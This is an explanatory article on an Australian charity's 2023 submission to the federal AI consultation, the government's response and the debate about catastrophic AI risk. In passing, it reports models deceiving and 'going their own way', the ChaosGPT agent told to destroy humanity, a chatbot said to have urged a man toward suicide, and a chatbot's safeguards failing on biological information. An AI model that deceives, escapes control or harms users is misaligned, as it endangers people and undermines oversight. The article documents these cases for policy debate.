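# Good Ancestors Policy's submission to Australia's 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation

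## The 2023 consultation and the government's starting position

In mid-2023 the Australian charity Good Ancestors Policy responded to a federal government discussion paper on artificial intelligence (AI). It asked the government to acknowledge that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and to build the national capability to assess the most advanced models. By July 2026 Australia had an AI Safety Institute, a type of government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks, usually without powers to regulate. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, called it "a national testing capability" and warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", as Weatherall reported in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). This is roughly what the charity had wanted a minister to say three years earlier,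 though it is harder to establish whether the charity had anything to do with the change.

### The charity and its chief executive

Later in 2023, the charity Good Ancestors Policy described its purpose as "reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity" in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), its submission to a state inquiry. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. A pandemic that killed millions and then ended would be catastrophic but not existential.

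The charity's chief executive, Greg Sadler, had spent 15 years in the Australian Public Service, including time in the home affairs, attorney-general's, and prime minister and cabinet departments, according to *Help Shape Australia’s AI Laws*, the notice for a workshop he gave in 2024. He hosted the workshop with the Sydney branch of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which ways of helping others do the most good. Many of them rank AI among the most serious dangers of the century. The charity had already worked with people in the movement in 2023, when it and the Australian EA AI Governance group announced that they were preparing a submission together in *Have your say on the Australian Government's AI policy*, a notice on the movement's online forum.

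### The discussion paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, on 1 June 2023. On the same day the government released a report from its advisory National Science and Technology Council on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) had developed the report. In *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons grouped the risks the report identified into three categories: technical failings such as poor security; harms to people in settings such as policing and health care; and damage to society at large, including threats to democracy, environmental costs and the market power of a few large companies. These risks are serious but far less severe than the catastrophes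 that concerned Good Ancestors Policy.

The department's stated aim was "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape", and it put 20 questions to the public, as the law firm Cornwalls noted in *Mind the Gap* (2023). It was also concerned, on economic grounds, that Australian businesses were slow to adopt AI, a point noted in Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023). The department excluded several subjects, including national security and purely military AI, but kept technologies with both civilian and military uses in scope. That boundary is relevant to catastrophic risk because the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon is largely a national security matter.

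The paper centred on a draft risk-based approach, in which regulatory duties grow with the risk assigned to an AI system or its use. The Mondaq article *Calculated risk* (2023) linked the idea to the European Union, which was then working on a law of the same type. The department sketched three risk levels, which King & Wood Mallesons set out with the examples for each.

| Level | Impact | Conditions of use | Examples |
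|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training | Spam filters, chess programs, customer service chatbots |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management | First-pass credit checks on business borrowers, generative AI that assesses teachers and students |
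| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with outside expert review, published explanations, further risk management | Surgical robots, self-driving cars |

The top risk level is worded broadly enough to cover a catastrophe, but its examples are much narrower. They show that the scheme was meant for an official or a company to consider a particular use of AI, such as surgery, and determine its risk level. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess. The department recognised this difficulty and asked, in one of its 20 questions, how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, but it offered no answer of its own.

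### What critics said was missing

The most developed criticism came from the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that researches and audits AI systems. In the institute's submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) objected to the risk levels themselves. They argued that risk has more than one dimension. A system may be very likely to discriminate unfairly but very unlikely to spread misinformation, so a single grade hides the information a regulator most needs. A standard list of controls for each grade would then miss some dangers and impose pointless costs elsewhere. They also expected developers to redesign products to fall outside the law's definition of AI. For ordinary applications, they preferred to apply existing law sector by sector and update it where AI created something new.

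McCalman and colleagues made an exception for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. They used a stricter definition, confined to models that "could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They argued that rules for particular uses come too late for these models, because the danger exists before anyone chooses a use. In their view, developers do not design a model's abilities one by one; abilities appear, often unpredictably, as developers train with more computing power. Researchers had already found that language models could help with the synthesis of chemical weapons and of pandemic-class agents. Testing cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because nobody can try every possible prompt. The institute wanted developers to have to show that a frontier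 model was safe before release, as drug makers do with drugs.

The last of those steps is the strongest because it holds even if abilities emerge more smoothly than the institute supposed. The institute concluded that the new risks from frontier models were "not acknowledged or addressed in the proposed approach" of the discussion paper. McCalman and colleagues quoted a mild passage from the paper, in which the department wrote that the extent of potential risks from advances such as generative AI "remains uncertain", and that it was time to consider further action "while continuing to foster uptake".

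Others made the complaint more bluntly. In *Submission to government* (2023), a member of the public told the department that it had overlooked catastrophic risks and framed the whole discussion around ethics. The writer distinguished ethical AI, which respects people's rights, from aligned AI, which does what its creators intend, and argued that a safe system must be both. In *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, a press release from Australians for AI Safety, Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum on the consultation in Melbourne, found it disappointing that the government could publish 42 pages "without mentioning the main thing people are talking about". The group, with Sadler as its spokesperson, sent the minister an open letter that July. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, its own account of the episode, Good Ancestors Policy recalled its worry that the government might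 be overlooking catastrophic and existential dangers "in pursuit of economic benefit".

Loughhead and the charity belonged to the same campaign, so their agreement counts for little by itself. The Gradient Institute's agreement counts for more because it reached its view through a technical argument about testing, without appealing to extinction risk. The department's paper did discuss harm, but mainly harm that people had already suffered. A Senate committee later drew on the paper for examples of AI that discriminates by race or sex, in the chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, on the Parliament of Australia's website.

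### The extinction statement and the minister

Two days before the discussion paper came out, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as Popular Science reported in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

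Several Australian researchers criticised the statement. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* collected objections from academics, including Professor Tim Miller, that the statement was hype that ignored the technology's real dangers and promoted "a strange ideology". Whittle, Hajkowicz and Naughtin (2023), of the national science agency CSIRO, were milder in *AI debate examined*. They thought that much of AI's future might prove "way more boring and uneventful than the headlines suggest", and they gave priority to bias, misinformation and wider social effects. The disagreement was partly about how likely extinction was and partly about which risks deserved attention. A person can think extinction very unlikely and still want a government to test AI for weapons-related abilities, which is close to the Gradient Institute's position. The objection that extinction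 risk distracts from present harms holds only if work on one takes money or time from the other, and Good Ancestors Policy asked the government to deal with present harms as well.

On the day Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, released the paper, breakfast television host David Koch read him the extinction statement and asked what regulation Australia needed. Husic did not address extinction in his reply, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published as *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*. He said people were worried that the technology was "getting ahead of itself". His example of harm was Robodebt, a federal scheme that had used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

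Australians for AI Safety accused Ed Husic, the industry minister, of dismissing catastrophic and existential harms as "darkly negative". He explained his views at more length in interviews. "What I've tried to do is not be an evangelist and not catastrophise", he said in June in *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. He called disinformation "a big threat" and credited AI with speeding up the development of COVID vaccines. In *Politics with Michelle Grattan*, he cited an estimate that AI could add up to $4 trillion to the economy by the early 2030s, and he worried that a faked image might push a government into a wrong decision. Earlier in the year he had told the National Press Club that the government would step in if businesses used AI irresponsibly, as Information Age reported in *Govt prepared to step in with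 AI regulation*. In his 1 June press release, *Safe and responsible AI*, on the department's ministerial site, he described the task as "a balancing act" and tied safeguards to public trust.

This position was coherent for a minister facing slow AI adoption after a recent scandal over automated decisions. Those circumstances explain why he put present harms first, but not why he thought the graver warnings were mistaken, and he did not argue in these interviews that they were. He had also taken one step toward what the campaigners wanted. When he met Altman that June, he asked that Australian scientists be able to study OpenAI's models, particularly before new generations were released, and by his account Altman agreed. He did not mention a government body to carry out this work.

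His own party had already raised the subject. In February 2023 the Labor backbencher Julian Hill told the House of Representatives that action on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, was "now urgent". He published the speech as *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Hill, 2023). Campaigners still expected little of the government. One commenter under *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post on the effective altruism forum, predicted that, judging by its record so far, Australia would be "a skeptical voice in any multilateral negotiations".

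### What a submission could do

The department extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August. It received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, because some were private, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Individuals sent about a fifth of the submissions, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (January 2024). The rest came from companies, industry bodies, universities, law firms, advocacy groups and others. The law firm HSF Kramer (November 2023) found that respondents from the AI industry disagreed about how the government should proceed.

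Good Ancestors Policy had tried to increase the number of submissions. About 50 people had attended its workshops by the time of the forum post, and roughly three-quarters of them said they were likely to make a submission. If all of them had done so, they would have contributed just under 40 responses, which is a noticeable share of the hundred or so from individuals but a small share of the total.

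A submission has no legal force. In 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told a review of online safety law that its role is to consult and then advise government. Ministers decide what to do with the advice, and Parliament has to pass any new law. Nobody has to adopt a submission or reply to it point by point, and the only commitment in the discussion paper was that feedback would "inform consideration across government". A respondent gains a place on the public record and a chance to give officials a detailed proposal while they are drafting options, and Sadler would have known the value of that from his years in the public service.

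A submission's influence is hard to trace because respondents often ask for similar things. The Gradient Institute also wanted a government body with technical expertise to advise ministers, help existing regulators and perhaps enforce rules on frontier models. The published submissions show who asked for such a body in 2023, but not whose request, if anyone's, influenced ministers.

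## What the submission asked for, and the case behind it

Good Ancestors Policy summarised its submission on its website as five requests to the federal government. The summary gives each request in a sentence or so and omits most of the argument, so little can be inferred from its exact wording. The charity explained its reasoning at length a few months later, in a separate submission to the New South Wales parliament in October 2023. That submission goes further than the federal summary in places and directly criticises the federal discussion paper.

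### The requests and the reasons for them

The charity first asked the government to acknowledge potential catastrophic and existential risks from AI. This would have required no spending or change in the law, but it could have led to further action, since a department that has not named a risk is unlikely to fund work on it or ask companies about it. In the New South Wales text, Good Ancestors Policy complained that the discussion paper ignored such risks, that the Chief Scientist's report had passed over them as "difficult to forecast", and that CSIRO had played them down because they were not "imminent". It cited a 2022 survey in which 48% of responding AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and a poll in which one in five Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years. The survey shows that worry was common among people who knew the technology,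 but it does not measure the risk itself. The poll is weaker evidence of the risk, though it suggests what voters might want from a minister.

The second request was to widen risk management. The government would deal with harms already happening, such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, and prepare for worse versions of them, such as personalised scams. It would also cover new dangers, including the misuse of abilities that emerge unexpectedly in a model and "rogue AIs", meaning autonomous systems that pursue dangerous goals. The charity saw these risks as continuous with one another. It suggested to New South Wales that a process for restricting "undress" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, might be a roadmap for graver risks. That may be true of the legal process, but banning an app need not teach a government anything about how to test a frontier model.

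The charity's most practical idea here was to use Australia's existing permit system for imported synthetic DNA to require foreign laboratories to screen every order. Screening would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone misuse biology. The evidence that AI might help was less settled. The charity relied partly on a 2023 study in which students without scientific training obtained harmful biological information from a chatbot within an hour. That result shows that the developer's safeguards failed, but not how much the students gained over an ordinary web search. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, addressed that question more directly in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Reporting his own company's findings, he said that current tools could already fill in some of the steps that people could not find on Google or in textbooks.

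The charity offered little evidence of the danger from rogue AI. Its main example was ChaosGPT, an automated agent that an anonymous user had told to destroy humanity, and which achieved nothing beyond some hateful posts and a search for information on nuclear weapons. The charity pointed out that no regulator or police force had stepped in, so only the system's incompetence had stopped it. The episode shows that somebody will try such a thing as soon as the tools exist, but not how soon the tools will be good enough to succeed.

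Third, the charity wanted Australia to lead and take part in international efforts to identify and reduce the full range of AI risks. Its October text cited the summit Britain was to hold on 1 November, with sessions on misuse, unpredictable advances in capability and loss of control. A commenter under *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* gave a defensive reason as well, arguing that Australia's geopolitical position meant it would do real harm to global efforts if it took the wrong approach.

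The last item on the list was access to justice, through a legal system that "appropriately holds people accountable for harms caused by AIs". In its New South Wales text, the charity was concerned with both the developer that makes a model and the deployer, such as a shop or a government agency, that uses it. The developer can warn "in the fine print" that the model may behave unpredictably, and the deployer, which cannot inspect or repair the model, accepts the risk because its competitors do. Good Ancestors Policy wanted both to be liable, and told New South Wales not to do business with a developer that refused liability. The charity returned to the subject when the Treasury reviewed consumer law in 2024. Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* describes its argument that the gap between what AI can do and how safe it is creates problems for the basic concepts of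 that law.

The charity also doubted that a government could solve the problem by making a named official accountable for each decision, and used chess to explain why. A skilled player can weigh a weak chess program's suggestions and give reasons for accepting or rejecting them. As the program improves, overruling it starts to make the results worse, and the player can no longer explain why a recommended move is good. An official who approves an AI system's recommendations, thousands at a time, would be in the same position. This is a good argument against relying on human sign-off alone. Liability for developers also has a limit, because it suits harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. No company could compensate the victims of a severe pandemic, so for harms on that scale somebody has to examine the model before release.

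### An Australian AI lab

The fourth request was to build safety capability in Australia. The charity wanted the government to fund AI safety research, improve its own expertise, and establish "an Australian AI lab to assess and build safe AI models in Australia". Assessing a model requires skilled staff and access to other people's systems, while building one near the frontier requires far more money and computing power. The summary gives no budget for either and doesn't indicate whether the lab could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

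In 2023 the charity asked for the testing that AI safety institutes do, and also for model-building, which is not their usual work. The request does not use the term "AI safety institute", so it is only roughly right to say that the charity asked for one. The term became current in November 2023, when Britain said it was establishing an institute of that name to evaluate models that leading companies were still developing, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced that Australia would work with it. By August 2024 the campaign had adopted the term, and a joint submission by more than 40 experts called for an Australian institute, according to Australians for AI Safety (2024).

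The campaign cited a mix of foreign bodies as examples. In its July 2023 media release, Australians for AI Safety named one in Singapore and one in the European Union, called them similar, and added that other countries, including Britain, had proposed safety-focused government labs.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation was only weeks old. *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), an announcement by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, said the foundation would develop an open-source toolkit that companies could use to test their own systems against agreed principles and share the resulting reports. Its seven guiding members included Google, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. It was closer to a government-backed industry standards project than to a laboratory where officials test models themselves.

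The European centre did have officials running technical tests, but they studied how the algorithms of large online platforms and search engines moderate content and recommend things to people. The centre also supports enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on those services, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *About ECAT*. Neither body had the job of finding out whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

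The British examples were closer to what the charity wanted. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce whose first stated purpose was to accelerate the country's capability in the technology. A later announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research at the forefront of the taskforce's work. The closest match to the charity's wording was in *A New National Purpose*, where two former party leaders, Blair and Hague (2023), proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, "to test, understand and control safe AI", as quoted in the forum post *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*. The laboratory would work with companies, recruit leading scientists and grow into an international network. The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader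 in AI* reported that it was also meant to become the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. In mid-2023, nothing in quite the form the charity requested existed in any country.

In October the charity cited all four and warned New South Wales that, without a similar lab in Australia or nearby, deploying safe AI in the country "might become impossible" as the systems grew more capable. That seems too strong, because a middle-sized country could use other governments' test results, as it does with many imported products, if it received them and had people able to judge them. Early access to models has turned out to be scarce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. This supports the view that expertise helps a lab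 get access, but it also suggests that an Australian lab might still have been left out.

### A second axis of risk

The charity's main criticism of use-based regulation appears in the New South Wales text. Under the state's rules, an AI system's risk depended on how someone used it, much like under the federal government's draft risk levels. Good Ancestors Policy proposed adding "a second axis" for the risk of the system itself, regardless of use. This axis would cover the system's potential for misuse, its unpredictability, its capacity to act autonomously, and whether it had any legitimate purpose.

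Suppose a local council uses a general-purpose language model to answer residents' questions about rubbish collection. The federal draft gave customer service chatbots as an example of low risk, and here a wrong answer might mean that a resident's bin isn't emptied for a week. The council would only need to complete a basic self-assessment, tell residents in general terms how the system worked, and train its staff.

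An assessor using the second axis would examine the model itself, rather than the council's use of it. They would ask whether a user can talk it into giving dangerous technical help, whether it sometimes manipulates people or encourages someone in distress to harm themselves, and whether its developer can explain its behaviour. The answers would be much the same if a hospital were using the model, because the abilities belong to the model. On this axis, the council's chatbot might rate as a serious risk, or at least an unknown one.

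Good Ancestors Policy cited a man who had ended his life after, by its account, a chatbot persuaded him to do so. It asked the inquiry to imagine the same thing happening through a state agency's customer service chatbot. The agency would be unable to explain why the model had acted as it did, and the rules on accountability would not fit because no official had decided that it should act that way.

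The example exposes a gap, but the remedy is awkward as the charity proposed it. A council cannot answer questions about a model's hidden abilities, and if it could, thousands of other organisations using the same model would have to repeat the work. The council's chatbot also adds little to the risk of misuse when anyone can use the same model elsewhere. The second axis makes more sense as a single check on each model, done by its developer or a public laboratory, with a result every deployer could use. The request for a lab and the criticism of the risk levels therefore depend on each other more than the short federal summary suggests.

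Good Ancestors Policy argued that New South Wales should not allow new frontier models unless developers could show that unpredictable behaviour was "highly unlikely". Developers would have to show this through interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of a model. The charity acknowledged "significant gaps in interpretability research" in the same document, so the rule, taken literally, would probably have kept every new frontier model out of the state.

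### The Gradient Institute's version

The Gradient Institute had drawn much the same distinction by 26 July, in its submission to the federal consultation. McCalman and colleagues separated "application risk", which arises when someone puts AI to a particular use, from "development risk", which exists before anyone has chosen a use. They illustrated it with narrow systems, which do a single task. A face recognition system cannot give a patient a wrong explanation of a blood test, so a regulator who knows its use knows roughly what can go wrong. A frontier model can do many different tasks, so its possible harms are not limited in this way.

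The charity wanted to add an axis to the government's existing ratings, while the institute thought preset ratings were the wrong tool even for ordinary applications. For frontier models, the institute proposed an approach like Australia's for medicines, nuclear technology and genetically modified organisms, where regulators control development as well as use. Its international proposals were also more detailed than those in the charity's summary. It wanted global safety standards with ways to verify and enforce them, and suggested that Australia sponsor a resolution at the UN General Assembly. It cited the Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, as a treaty that had worked. It was also wary of rules so heavy that they would entrench the leading companies, a danger the charity's list did not include.

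The two organisations wrote separately and for different reasons, and the department should have taken the criticism more seriously from an institute that audits AI systems than from a second letter by the same campaign. However, their evidence was less independent than their reasoning, since the institute's submission and the charity's October text cite the same three papers on dangerous uses of AI. The institute's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, and its chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, had also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, as noted in Gradient Institute's *Tech Policy Design Centre hopeful on AUS AI*. Simpson-Young later gained a more direct route to ministers than any submission when he joined the government's temporary AI Expert Group in February 2024 (Gradient Institute, *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group*,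 2024).

### The letter and the workshops

The charity also relied on an open letter to Husic, which Australians for AI Safety published on 21 July 2023. The date comes from Mulheron's (2023) radio report. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* lists the letter's four requests to the minister: recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address these uncertain risks alongside known ones, work with other countries on governance, and support research into AI safety. These overlap heavily with the charity's five requests but omit the lab and legal accountability. The accompanying media release did mention a lab, and said Australia had yet to propose one.

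The release described the signatories as a cross-section of Australian AI expertise. It named Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence at Deakin University, who wanted regulation to require transparency from AI companies. He thought it unsafe and unethical to release increasingly advanced systems before anyone had the tools to analyse and monitor them. A person could accept this argument for testing without any view on extinction. Not every signatory was a researcher. Kyriacos, who organised supporters and worked in startups, said in an email to politicians, which he later posted online, that he had signed and that the group had called for "an AI Commission (or similar body)". A commission sounds more like a regulator than a research lab, so the campaign had evidently decided that it wanted an institution before it decided which kind.

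The charity also held workshops, online and in cities including Brisbane and Perth, for people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities. It drew policy ideas from experts and two databases of proposals, and helped participants turn them into their own submissions. About 70% of those who gave feedback said they would have been unlikely to write one otherwise. Organisers later counted more than 70 community submissions.

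The figure of 70 is the organisers' own count, and some of those submissions may have come from groups. If the count is right and most came from individuals, they made up perhaps two-thirds of the hundred or so submissions that individuals sent. Even allowing for that uncertainty, officials reading the individual responses would have come across catastrophic risk repeatedly. They might also have noticed similarities between the responses. One writer, who had prepared his answers with a Melbourne AI safety group, asked for a national laboratory and offered Sentinel as a model, much as the charity did. Departments usually discount coordinated responses, with some reason, because 70 people who have worked from shared material have not made 70 independent assessments. The responses are still evidence that some citizens cared enough to spend an evening on the matter.

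### Mars colonies and kitchen knives

People on the government's side reportedly raised two objections at a public town hall in August 2023. Good Ancestors Policy told the New South Wales inquiry that a key federal adviser had compared thinking about the largest risks to the Wright brothers thinking about how to regulate a Mars colony. It said a senior public servant had compared AI to a kitchen knife, an everyday item that is dangerous in narrow circumstances and probably needs no special regulation. The charity named neither speaker. A supporter of the campaign gave a similar account elsewhere. Both accounts come from people who disagreed with the remarks, so the speakers may have made their points more carefully than reported.

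The knife comparison is a fair defence of use-based regulation, since the law punishes stabbing without banning kitchen knives. The charity first replied that undress apps are nothing like kitchen knives because they have no proper place in society. This is true but irrelevant, because an undress app has one obvious use, which a use-based scheme could easily catch. The charity's other replies were better. Knives are not about to become suddenly more capable, nobody is close to making one that acts by itself, and one person with a knife cannot cause a pandemic. The Gradient Institute's list of technologies that Australia controls during development illustrates the general rule that governments regulate the thing itself when its worst use is severe enough and they cannot count on stopping the person who attempts it. Whether frontier models had reached that level by 2023 was open to dispute,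 but the knife comparison assumes they had not.

The charity took the Mars remark as a forecast and replied that hardly any experts would be confident that advanced AI was some 150 years away. This was a sound point about timing, although the 48% figure it had quoted was about how bad the outcome might be, not how soon advanced AI would arrive. But the remark can also mean that the Wright brothers could not have written sensible rules for a Mars colony, even if one had been only 20 years away, because they had no idea what it would look like. That objection has some force against the charity's more detailed proposals, such as the interpretability requirement. It has much less force against a laboratory, because a government that does not know what a technology will become has more reason to employ people who can examine each new version.

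Official opinion changed within about a year. The department's next paper, in September 2024, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, as Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* noted. In July 2026, in a speech that Weatherall reported, the assistant minister, Charlton, warned of unintended behaviour by AI. That behaviour, which had already occurred, fell short of a catastrophe, but it was one of the dangers the charity had listed.

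## The interim response of January 2024, request by request

The consultation closed in August 2023, and the government took more than five months to reply. In the meantime, it signed a short international declaration that went further than its own discussion paper. Australia, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed on the declaration at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also warned of "unintended issues of control", where a model does something other than what people meant it to do.

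In the declaration, governments agreed on an agenda that included tools for safety testing and "developing relevant public sector capability", which is close to what Good Ancestors Policy had asked the Australian government for three months earlier. The declaration did not use the word "existential" or oblige any country to pass a law, and it left governments free to choose policies that suited their own circumstances.

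The minister, Husic, added in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* that Australia would help test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. Countries would also produce an annual State of the Science report on frontier AI, and Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist, would sit on the panel overseeing it. Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes to support the testing.

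Another Australian group, the Gradient Institute, published its own recommendations five days before the summit opened. In *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) urged Australia to take a leading role. They argued that larger powers could accept the country as an honest broker because it had scientific expertise but little commercial stake in the technology. They also wanted the word "liability" to feature prominently in the discussions and to cover the development and release of frontier models as well as their use, but the declaration does not contain the word.

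### What the government promised

The Australian Government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. Its main proposal was to consider mandatory guardrails for those who develop or deploy AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings". The government used "guardrails" to mean duties of testing, transparency and accountability. Possible duties included testing before and after release, perhaps by independent experts, and public reporting on what a system can and cannot do. Low-risk uses would continue "largely unimpeded". The government had not decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one.

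It was also unclear how firmly the government had decided on mandatory rules. Near the start of the response, the government described its immediate focus as "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, but later as "whether" they were. Lawyers tended toward the firmer reading. The title of HSF Kramer's *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024) goes beyond what the government had committed to, and Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* concluded that the government would seek to regulate. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released a brief to its minister that described the position more cautiously, as a statement that the government would "consider mandatory safeguards".

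In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic set out three measures that were to start at once. The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the industry, would work with companies on a voluntary AI Safety Standard. Officials would discuss voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material. A temporary expert group would advise on the guardrails. Businesses had complained that they could not find their way through the many existing sets of AI principles, and the safety standard was meant to turn these into one practical guide. Despite its name, it had little to do with testing frontier models.

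### How the five requests fared

| What the charity requested | The government's position | What the government undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge catastrophic and existential risks | Frontier AI poses "substantial risks to humanity" | Act consistently with the Bletchley Declaration |
| Manage present, worsening and new risks | Current rules do not sufficiently address high-risk uses or frontier models | Consult on guardrails for high-risk settings; consider obligations for frontier models |
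| Lead and take part in international efforts | Australia has "a strong interest" in global governance of AI risks | Support the State of the Science report; engage with other countries; consider a larger role for Australian experts in standards bodies |
| Build safety capability, including an Australian lab | Britain and the United States are setting up safety institutes | Set up a temporary expert group; no Australian lab or institute |
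| Hold people accountable for harms caused by AI | The response to harms after they occur needs more work | Consider further changes to existing laws; no AI liability scheme |

The charity got part of the acknowledgement it wanted. The government used the phrase "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" in its own voice, among the principles for its future work, and this was stronger than anything Husic had said in his interviews the previous June. But the phrase comes under the heading of being "a trusted international partner", and the government did not explain what the risks were or how likely it thought them. The word "existential" does not appear in the plain-text copy of the response kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, though that copy may lack footnotes and tables. "Catastrophic" appears there once, where officials report that submitters feared "catastrophic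 and unforeseen harms" from the outputs of AI systems, although the government itself had signed a warning of catastrophic harm in England two months earlier.

The government moved some way towards the request to manage a wider range of risks. In the discussion paper, it had only asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose models. In the interim response, it said that existing rules did not sufficiently address frontier models and that it needed to consider specific obligations for them. It also recorded the objection that a risk-based approach would miss unpredictable risks, particularly from general-purpose frontier models, which is close to the charity's argument for a second axis. One of its new principles based duties on the risk from "the use, deployment or development of AI", which could cover what the Gradient Institute had called development risk.

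The government's actions were narrower than its principles. Its formal list of steps for preventing harm contained guardrails for high-risk settings, the voluntary standard and work on watermarking, but no separate item for frontier models. The repeated use of "legitimate" to describe those settings also suggests that the focus was not on the charity's gravest concern. Rules for legitimate high-risk settings, such as hospitals that use AI to diagnose patients, would do little about someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen unless they also bound the model's developer. The government's discussion of malicious use covered cybercrime and "other digital threats" but left out the declaration's concern about biotechnology.

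The government had not yet defined "high-risk", and The Conversation's *Australia plans to regulate high-risk AI. Here's how to do that successfully* asked who would write the definition. The article argued that risk depends on context, not on the tool itself. Knitting needles, for instance, are harmless at home, but airport security restricts them on planes. This improves on the kitchen-knife argument the charity had heard at the town hall because it allows for strict rules where the stakes are high. It still doesn't quite fit frontier models. Airport security can take needles away before boarding, but there is no equivalent checkpoint for a model that anyone can download, so any check has to come before release.

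The government went furthest in meeting the request about international work. It promised to carry out its Bletchley commitments, help shape global governance, and look for ways to support safe AI in its region. It would also consider how to strengthen Australian experts' role in the bodies that write technical standards. Most of this required little of the government, and Husic had already announced the most specific parts in November. Whether it amounted to leadership is debatable. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australian Government's interim AI response a sensible first step* suggested that Australia take a more active role by using an international science network to build support for the Bletchley Declaration across Asia and the Pacific.

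Good Ancestors Policy used "capability" to mean the ability to judge whether a model is safe, while the government mostly meant the ability of Australian businesses to develop and adopt AI. The government listed A$75.7 million from the 2023–24 Budget, announced in May 2023, before the consultation began. Of this, $34.5 million continued programs for training graduates, $21.6 million expanded the National AI Centre, and $17 million paid for centres to help small and medium businesses use AI. The remaining $2.6 million matches money that the National AI Centre was already due to receive that year from an earlier budget. No item was for assessing frontier models.

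The government noted the British and American institutes, and an agreement between Britain and Singapore's media and technology regulator to build evaluation tools, but it did not explain why Australia should not have its own institute. There was a case for waiting, since the foreign institutes were only months old and the government observed that nobody was developing frontier AI in Australia. But it also pointed out that Australian companies could build overseas models into their products, which is a reason for Australia to have people who can examine those models.

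The government offered the least on the charity's last request, which concerned access to justice. It admitted that it needed to do more to deal adequately with harms after they occurred, and reported that submitters had named at least ten areas of law that might need updating or clarifying. One open question was whether people who make deepfakes could be liable for misleading conduct under consumer law. The government agreed to consider these suggestions. For the future guardrails, it mentioned designated roles with responsibility for AI safety, training for developers and deployers, and, in Husic's press release, "clearer expectations of accountability". None of this would settle who pays when a model causes harm that neither its developer nor its deployer foresaw. Designated roles also resemble the human sign-off that the charity distrusted.

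### How people received it

Most of the people who commented that week were pleased. In iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*, Kate Pounder, chief executive of the Tech Council, said clarity about regulation would help businesses plan. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering welcomed the prospect of expert testing and wanted consumer advocates to have a say in setting the risk thresholds. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) also approved, taking the response as recognition that existing laws did not protect Australians from harm (UTS, 2024).

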